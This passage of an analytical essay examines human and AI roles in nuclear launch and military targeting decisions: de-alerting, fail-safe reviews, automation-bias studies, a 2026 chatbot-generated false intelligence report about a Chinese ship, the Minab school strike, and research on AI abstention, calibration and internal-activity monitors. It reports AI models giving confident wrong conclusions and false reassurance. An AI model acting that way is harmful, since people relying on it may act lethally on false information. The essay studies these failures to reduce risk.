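This works in theory, but a frightened government could reinstate the plans, and officials who believed the silo missiles mattered would want them ready. Making the step harder to reverse would leave more time to calm the crisis, but a government that changed its mind would also feel exposed for longer. The reply is also less convincing for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles. Neither side could easily check the other's switches. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without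 a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

The United States could still act alone, since a switch in an American silo prevents a mistaken American launch whatever Russia does. Eugene Habiger, a former head of Strategic Command, said in 2016 that the forces would be off alert within hours of a presidential order. But The Cipher Brief reported that Congress's defence bill for fiscal 2022 again barred the Pentagon from reducing the missiles' alert level or preparing to do so.

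American restraint might also have influenced China. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) warned that Chinese officers wanted to put nuclear weapons on alert and build an early-warning system, and that new warning systems tend to produce more false alarms. It considered American policy the largest outside influence on China's choice. China has since moved towards launching on warning, so a change in American policy would now have to lead China to reverse that move.

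### Relying on submarines

The replies so far depend heavily on submarines. When the United States first deployed silo missiles, they had clear advantages over submarine missiles in accuracy and communications. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) argues that submarine missiles are now at least as accurate, that the Navy can communicate reliably with the submarines, and that an enemy can't attack submarines it can't find. A president who relied on submarines could wait until the attack was over and someone had established who was responsible.

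Supporters of launch under attack answer that new technology may make submarines easier to find. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence of this. They add that many silo missiles would survive, and that a government could bring back launch under attack if both forces became vulnerable. Bringing it back over several years would be reasonable, but doing so during a crisis would start the race that critics fear.

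Supporters of submarines also disagree about what to do with the silos. Montoya and Kemp treat surviving silo missiles as insurance against the loss of submarines, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists wants to retire the missiles. The group concedes in *US ICBMs Are Superfluous and Increase the Risk of Mistaken Nuclear War* that this is unlikely to happen soon. Until then, it wants a new procedure for assessing warnings and deciding on a launch that can take longer than a missile's 30-minute flight.

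### A second official

Another proposal would require someone else, such as the vice president or defence secretary, to agree before a launch. According to *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, the president has sole authority mainly because a decision might have to be made very quickly. The practice is older than intercontinental missiles, so the need for speed better explains why it has lasted than why it began. If the president no longer had to decide within minutes, there would be time to ask a second person.

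Requiring a second official's consent does not by itself add time to decide, and it gives an enemy another person to kill or cut off. Suppose aides could reach any given official 95% of the time in a surprise attack. Requiring two particular officials to agree would lower the chance of a valid order from 95% to about 90%. If any one of three officials could give the second consent, the chance would return to almost 95%, provided a strike on Washington did not kill all three together.

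The rule could also apply only until a nuclear weapon had exploded, so the president would need consent to strike first or to launch on warning but could retaliate alone. A second official who saw the same false data might make the same mistake, though, so requiring consent would work better against a reckless president than against a convincing false alarm. Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep sole authority and train advisers instead. They also recommended that the emergency conference not pressure the president to decide.

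### Calling the other capital

Washington and Moscow have had a direct communication link since 1963. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), wants to build a more resilient global system called CATALINK. A link could help officials explain an accident or a test before the other side responds, although it can't slow a missile. One such test was China's launch of a missile into the Pacific in July 2026.

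However, an attacker would also claim that nothing was wrong. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, there was a 78% chance that the attack was real. If an innocent government always denied attacking and a guilty one did so 90% of the time, a denial would lower that chance only to about 76%. Details that the other side can check would help more. In 1995, for example, the planned course of the Norwegian research rocket might have reassured the Russians sooner. The link is therefore most useful for accidents and misunderstandings, and it helps only if people answer it and trust that the message is genuine.

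### Fail-safe reviews

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it does not cause a disaster when part of it breaks. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the nuclear use of the term to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Under the Air Force's plan, bombers could take off on warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. If communications failed, they would turn back, so launching them left more time to decide whether to attack.

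Missiles can't be recalled after launch. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, lists a system for destroying them after a mistaken launch as one possible safeguard. An enemy might steal the destruct signal and use it to stop a real retaliation, although encryption could make that as hard as forging a launch order. The bigger problem is that Russia would detect the missiles and might fire before the United States destroyed them. A president who thought a launch was reversible might also order one on weaker evidence.

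A *fail-safe review* is an independent examination of the safeguards against accidental, unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive ones. In the first, from 1990 to 1992, a commission under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick produced more than 50 measures. The review led the Navy to add coded control devices to its submarine missiles in the late 1990s.

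Congress ordered the second review in its defence legislation for fiscal 2022. The review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the command system, and the systems that detect and assess attacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that campaigned for the review, says in its *Failsafe Review* (2022) that the aim was to find ways to prevent mistakes, including a launch after a false warning.

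Nothing about the review's findings appears to be public, so outsiders don't know whether the reviewers recommended more time for the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had taken place, but the Initiative's account is probably right because it worked with Congress on the mandate.

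In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new round of reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), it argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI assessments, or has too little time to do otherwise. It wants governments to establish where they use AI across their nuclear work, including intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It also warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that testing can adequately validate the technology.

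Governments can hold such reviews without negotiating with anyone, which matters when arms control is failing. But they can also keep the results secret and ignore them. Berghofer cites France as evidence that some openness is possible. France publishes the structure of its nuclear controls, which separate responsibility for security from responsibility for carrying out orders, and reports to parliament on them. Outsiders can therefore learn who is responsible, but not whether the safeguards work.

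A proposal in War on the Rocks would give reviewers a common standard by setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. This would force governments to state how much risk they accept. But their estimates of the actual probability would be uncertain, because there has never been an accidental nuclear launch from which to calculate a rate.

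### Would AI give leaders more time?

Messmer suggests that AI could give leaders more time to decide, but the benefit would be limited in an actual missile attack. If software saved three minutes in assessing the warning and preparing the briefing, the president in Blair's timetable could start deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10. The president could use the extra time to consult advisers or call Moscow, but would have no independent confirmation of the attack during those minutes because the radar report would come no sooner.

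AI might give officials more time to decide by warning them before any missile is launched. Chambers and colleagues recommend better *pre-tactical warning*, which means spotting signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. Software that found such signs a day early would give officials a day to investigate, disperse forces or negotiate. It could also mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, and the officials' response might then alarm the other side.

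Even if AI saves commanders time, they may not use it to deliberate. Agahi reports that AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, a conventional war. To warn against acting on inadequately verified intelligence, Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The war shows that faster analysis can lead to faster strikes, although it does not show how much time commanders spent deliberating before and after adopting the software.

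In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes a head of Strategic Command who said in 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage". Kimball warns that faster processing allows faster operations, which may make it harder for people to oversee decisions and the plans behind them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) also expect AI to speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. If so, a president who gained three minutes from AI might use them up reading the extra information.

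A conventional force often gains by striking sooner, so commanders have an incentive to use any time they save to attack earlier. That incentive may be weaker during a missile attack. In launch on warning, the deadline depends on when the incoming missiles will arrive, and firing at minute 12 instead of minute 17 gains little. Minutes saved in analysis could therefore give the president more time to decide, unless officials added more briefings or the enemy deployed faster missiles. The incentive to hurry returns if the plan is to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can use them.

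Governments could use exercises to test the claim that AI would give leaders more time to think. They could record when the person playing the president first hears of the attack, when the radar report arrives and when the order goes out, then compare the times with and without the AI software. No such figures appear to be public, so the claim remains untested.

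## How dependable is the human veto?

The first disagreement is over how far to trust the person at the veto point. Those who would rely on people cite the near misses, in which a person or procedure halted the process in time. Others, who would build the pause into the system or do without one, can answer that the near misses are a very poor sample.

### What the near misses can't show

A list of near misses could hardly include a false alarm that ended in nuclear war, because few historians would have survived to record it. The list would therefore look the same whether people stop 60% of false warnings or 99% of them.

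The evidence would be weak even without this bias. Suppose the six episodes described earlier were a random sample and human restraint succeeded in all six. A success rate as low as 61% would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). If we count only the three episodes in which a person's judgment was the main factor, the rate could be as low as 37% by the same standard.

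The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because people rarely write about routine successes. A fair count of human pauses would include all the first-level conferences at which NORAD's crews dismissed a possible threat. Including them would raise the success rate, though many of those decisions were probably easy.

A dependable veto also has to let true warnings through. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft. The officer who took the call, Kermit Tyler, told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers. The aircraft were on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor. Tyler had relied on knowledge from outside the sensor data, as Petrov later did.

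### Three occasions when people fired

Conventional air defence offers failures that people survived to investigate.

On 1 September 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 from Anchorage to Seoul strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet officers assumed they were tracking another. In transcripts included in the International Civil Aviation Organization's 1993 report, General Valery Kamensky, who commanded air defences in the Soviet Far East, said they had to find out whether the plane was civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded a Sakhalin air base, dismissed the idea because the plane had come in over Kamchatka without identifying itself. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, later said he had seen two rows of windows and known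 it was a civilian type, but he did not tell his controllers, and they did not ask. The airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, and nobody had called it on the international emergency frequency.

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and the captain fired about seven minutes later. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and sending a military code. One officer had called out that the plane might be a commercial flight. The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to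 fit the attack they expected. The crew also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given the crew a wider picture. The software's definition of an anti-radar missile was much broader than the threat in Iraq required. Such missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force flew no missions in that war,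 so the crew had good reason to doubt the classification. But their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

In each case, information that could have stopped the shot was close at hand. Osipovich had seen the windows, the Vincennes had recorded the climb, and the Tornado was about to turn. In the first two cases somebody raised the right doubt, but the attack went ahead because officers treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise.

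Investigators study these cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the near misses can't be used to estimate a success rate either. Air defence crews also have standing permission to fire in self-defence, which missile warning crews do not. Still, the cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a frightened person naturally waits. Whether people act or wait seems to depend on which mistake they fear more.

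### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook errors it has not flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both tendencies in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. Students with a computer aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for the same events among students who monitored the instruments without an aid. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

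Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) examined the question using a task closer to military work. In this preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course could therefore make an officer more likely to over-rely on AI, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Participants also faced no danger, and no lives depended on their answers.

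Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These were professionals doing familiar work, and a president facing a nuclear alarm would not be.

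Language models may make the problem worse, because they give fluent reasons. Defense One (2026) described research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people stop scrutinising a language model's answers. In that work, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were right. In the first experiment, a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. On those figures, the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time (15 ÷ 40). This low threshold explains why sensible organisations adopt these tools. But a veto exists for the cases in which the machine is wrong, and in those cases people did worse with the AI than without it.

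Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tested the decision to launch in a virtual-reality simulation. The participant plays the American president and learns that about 300 missiles seem to be on their way. Advisers present three options for nuclear retaliation, with estimates of between 5 million and 45 million deaths, and the participant has about 15 minutes to decide. In early results that the Guardian reported in 2021, about 90% of 79 participants chose one of the three options. They could decline all three but, as in a real briefing, nobody argued for doing so. The participants were volunteers, not presidents, and knew that nobody would die, which may have made it easier to choose retaliation. Even so, the result is a warning about relying on a leader's dread of nuclear war when advisers present only options for a nuclear strike.

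Public experiments on serving officers are scarce. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about AI-enabled weapons and found that some would support using systems they did not trust. His surveys measure attitudes, which may not predict whether an officer would catch a false report during a night shift. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this ability in serving officers.

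### The Chinese ship

The story of the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 comes from Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an exclusive for CNN that relied on four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence:

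1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
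4. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

One source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". China might only have protested, but American troops would have been boarding a Chinese vessel by force during another war.

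If the sources are right, nobody would have planned the boarding without the chatbot's conclusion. Human failures were just as necessary. The analyst did not check the conclusion against the manifest, and commanders acted on a report whose basis they had not examined. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes officials realizing late in the process that AI had produced the contents, which suggests that the report did not make its origin obvious. Its familiar format would have made it look like ordinary analysis.

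Much remains unknown, including which chatbot the analyst used, whether its output indicated any uncertainty, and what prompted the officials to look again. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

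Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. NORAD's crews went back to their sources within minutes in 1979 and 1980. In this case, going back to the sources also caught the error, but only after a false report had passed through the chain of command as a finished product.

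The averted boarding is also a near miss, and it shares the biases of the near-miss record. CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before. Reporters heard about this one because it went so far, and there is no public count of the errors that analysts caught at their desks or that nobody caught.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157, by a UN mission, to the 168 children and 14 adults reported by Iranian state media. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), citing satellite imagery analysed by Amnesty International, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated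 them between 2013 and 2016. About a decade later, American records still listed the school site as a military facility.

The military had several chances to find the mistake. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note saying the site was a school.

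The pace left little room for checking. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. That is an average of one strike every 86 seconds, but planners had prepared many of the targets in advance and several teams could work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. To review every target, people would still have had to finish more than 1,000 reviews before the strikes.

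How much AI had to do with the strike is still in dispute.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Records wrongly listed the school as a military site | Several news organisations, citing officials | Well supported; the error was in the intelligence records |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | Specific, but no official finding is public |
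| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg | Plausible; the Pentagon says Maven does not select targets on its own |
| Too much reliance on AI contributed | Officials who described an unreleased inquiry to Bloomberg | Unconfirmed, and one cause among several |
| A person made the final decision | The Pentagon's description of its process; the retired general David Petraeus | Likely, though Petraeus was stating a belief |

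The Bloomberg findings reached a wider public through summaries, some of them careless. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the article, which lists old intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts alongside reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) more cautiously calls AI's role unresolved. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered early on whether AI models were to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

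AI may have mattered mainly by increasing the number of targets. Bad records have led to mistaken strikes before, and a human planner using the same database could have listed the same building. But a smaller staff without Maven could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and might have had less reason to skip the warnings. This is an inference that only the unreleased inquiry could confirm.

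In the 2026 school strike, people went ahead despite warnings of uncertainty in the databases, whereas Petrov doubted a computer that reported high confidence. At least some commanders knew of the warnings and disregarded them, which is hard to call automation bias and is more simply explained by their wanting to hit the targets.

The military has been slow to learn from the mistake. After a noteworthy strike, it usually orders a third, deeper stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen found that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it. That investigation reached Central Command in April, and sources complained that the command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers avoid similar errors while the strikes continued.

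*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, describes dozens of modifications to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases by itself.

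These changes are sensible, but a new flag is another warning, and commanders reportedly bypassed the old ones. The important safeguard would be to keep a target with stale data off the list until someone has checked it, and the public accounts don't show whether that now happens.

### When approval becomes a formality

Some approvals are nominal from the start. According to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. The magazine reported that they spent about 20 seconds on each person, although the military knew that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that analysts examine targets independently.

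A commander can also genuinely approve an attack after considering the wrong question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, during which Maven's image-recognition software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who says that they were farm workers driving home. The software had detected only a vehicle, so people still had to judge whether its occupants were dangerous, and the software's speed gave them no more evidence of that.

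Three remedies come up most often: showing the machine's uncertainty and sources, requiring a human judgment first, and appointing a dissenter.

A label saying "chatbot conclusion, not checked against the manifest" would probably have stopped the Chinese ship report at the first reader. Some experimental evidence supports expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and AI answers. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the AI said in the first person that it was unsure, though they still accepted some. Explanations are riskier, because they can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right, as Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). A list of sources can also reassure a reader who never opens them. In Minab, though, commanders could already see the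 uncertainty.

Requiring people to answer before they see the machine's answer gives them something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs on 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them least. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study also answered first but could still be misled. The method takes time, so at a pace of 1,000 targets a day a command might manage it only for a random sample. It also works only if the person has independent evidence. A reviewer in the Minab case who looked first at the old record would have written "naval base" and then agreed with the software. One who looked first at recent imagery might have noticed a school. In missile warning, the crew could record its reading of the raw sensor data before the software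 displayed an assessment, as long as the software had not replaced that data.

The third remedy, a dissenter, has a mixed record. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that groups thought more creatively in response to someone who really disagreed than to someone playing the part. In a follow-up to their flight simulator study, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as individuals. Kamensky held a senior position when he raised the right doubt in 1983, but it changed nothing. A dissenter probably needs separate evidence and the authority to hold the action until someone answers the objection.

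Even a good dissenter will lose credibility as the software improves. Suppose the dissenter objects to 80% of wrong recommendations and, by mistake, to 1% of sound ones. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 recommendations produce 80 correct objections and 9 mistaken ones, so an objection is right about 90% of the time. If the software is wrong only once in 1,000, the same number of recommendations produces an average of 0.8 correct objections and about 10 mistaken ones, so an objection is right about 7% of the time. Colleagues will learn to dismiss objections. It may still be worth hearing every objection if each takes ten minutes and following a wrong recommendation would kill 150 people, but an organisation that judges dissenters by how often they are right will get rid of them.

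Accountability can also help. In another of Skitka's experiments, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Officers who expect to justify how many targets they approve may well make more. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting when a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a rule could not prevent the first strike on a school, but it might prevent another, and it would make speed less attractive because errors would have consequences.

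### Evidence that would settle the question

Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and managers record how often the screener notices. Armed forces could test warning crews and target reviewers in a similar way, mixing simulated false alarms with simulated attacks and not telling participants in advance which were which. The test would have to run on simulators with no connection to live systems, because in 1979 test data made NORAD's screens show a Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening.

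To show with 95% confidence that crews stop at least 95% of false warnings, they would have to stop 59 in a row without a miss. Showing a 99% success rate would take 299 in a row. Crews would also need a similar series of trials in which the warning is correct, because a crew that dismissed every warning would pass the first test. Running both series with crews alone, crews advised by AI, and software alone would show which arrangement acts on fewer false warnings and which dismisses fewer real ones.

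A command could also help assess the veto by logging how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, how many they reject and how many rejections later prove correct. The rejection rate means little on its own, because a rate near zero could come from excellent software or from reviewers who approve everything. The command could distinguish the two by planting errors in some recommendations and checking whether reviewers reject them.

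The most useful evidence about Minab probably already exists in the unreleased inquiry, which may show who closed the warning about old data, whether anyone opened a recent image of the site, and whether the school would have been on the list without Maven. The answers would indicate whether the veto failed because of the software, the pace or the commanders' priorities, each of which needs a different fix.

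## Can a machine tell when it does not know?

A confidence threshold or an automatic handover works only if the software can recognise that its evidence is weak. People who want to build the pause into machines think engineers can give software this ability, while people who prefer human judgment doubt it. Most tests that put AI models through simulated crises do not measure this ability.

*Restraint* means choosing less force. *Consistency* means giving the same answer to the same question. *Recognised doubt* means holding back because the evidence is thin, and going ahead when it is strong. A program that recommended waiting after every alarm would be restrained and consistent, but it would not show recognised doubt, because it would wait even when three independent sensors agreed.

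### Guessing and abstaining

Language models often guess when they should abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the tests developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

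Kalai and colleagues propose stating a different scoring rule in the question. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention a threshold *t*, such as 0.75. A model then gets the highest expected score by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such a rule. The main tests used four families of small open models, each at three stages of training, and 1,000 short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, even though a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

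Moon then removed the hardest part of the task by telling the models how likely their answer was to be correct and asking whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on Moon's measure, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

So a tool that often replies "insufficient evidence" may be reacting to the wording of its instructions. Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

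Engineers can also take the decision to answer away from the model. They calibrate its estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, then apply the threshold outside the model, as they would with a classifier's score. Moon found that this keeps the software from answering more often as the threshold rises, which did not happen when the models applied the threshold themselves. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply giving the model the option to say "I abstain". A simulated missile attack differs from a real one far more than one set of trivia questions differs from another.

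The best models have become much better at answering factual questions. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test of knowledge and guessing, the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the gain does not come from an easier test.

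Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. When it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 had the most knowledge but was much worse than Gemini at recognising where its knowledge ended. Gemini's low share does not by itself show good judgement, though, because a model that declined every question would score 0% on the same measure.

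These questions also have answers that somebody knows, so the only doubt is about the model's memory. With an ambiguous missile warning, the evidence might not justify a firm answer from anyone. A model that is good at recognising gaps in its memory could still be bad at recognising inconclusive evidence.

### Unfamiliar input

Making a model larger does not reliably solve the problem of unfamiliar input. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on data unlike their training data, and that small models trained to say "I don't know" sometimes beat models ten times their size that lack this training. Training a model to reason at length may even make it worse at abstaining, according to research cited in *PhantomBench* (2026).

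*PhantomBench* tested language models on concepts that do not exist and found that their behaviour on these was a good guide to their behaviour on rare real ones. This is encouraging for engineers who have to test software without real examples. They could invent a missile with an odd flight path and see whether the software flags it as unrecognised. However, the finding is about language models answering questions in words, and it may not carry over to classifiers that read infrared or radar data.

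A detector must also recognise trouble early enough to be useful. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied programs that monitor a language model's internal activity for signs that its text is about to collapse into endless repetition. The usual score measures how well these monitors separate failed responses from healthy ones, but not when they raise the alarm. Monitors with almost identical scores differed greatly in timing. On two of three models, the best monitors typically raised the alarm 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words) before the repetition began. On the third, the alarm usually came after the repetition had started.

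A military buyer who saw only the usual score could therefore choose a monitor that detects a failure after the software has sent its recommendation. De Negri and colleagues could measure the timing because they had many examples of the failure, each with its starting point marked, but missile warning has no comparable set of examples.

### No attacks to learn from

No country with an early-warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before such systems existed, and each involved a single bomb from an aircraft. Engineers can count a warning system's false alarms, but the historical record gives them no evidence of how often it would miss a real attack.

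To learn when to pause, software would also need examples of doubtful alarms that turned out to be real, and there are none. If engineers trained it only on past alarms, it would learn that every alarm is false. Simulated attacks contain only the surprises their designers thought of, and enemy planners would try to think of others.

The gap affects judgments about people too. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that no great power has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another, so the norm against using them might be weaker than it looks. Humans can at least draw on experience of other emergencies, though nobody knows how well it would transfer.

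### When the warning feed is missing

Severe weather allows a better test because officials issue real warnings every day, and researchers can compare software's answers with the warnings in force at the time. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) recorded official American alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 quiet ones. Fadurudeen varied whether the model received the alerts and which instructions came with them, then labelled every response from the active-alert cases by hand.

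| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some hazard reported on a quiet day | Moderate or worse hazard reported on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, and an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

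A response gave *false reassurance* if it described conditions as calm, or free of any immediate threat, during an official alert. No response explicitly denied that an alert existed. Without the alerts, the model reassured some people who were in danger and alarmed others who were not.

Instructing the model to say that it could not see live alerts and to point to official sources did not help. Only 12 of the 69 responses mainly did so, and the small rise in false reassurance could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40).

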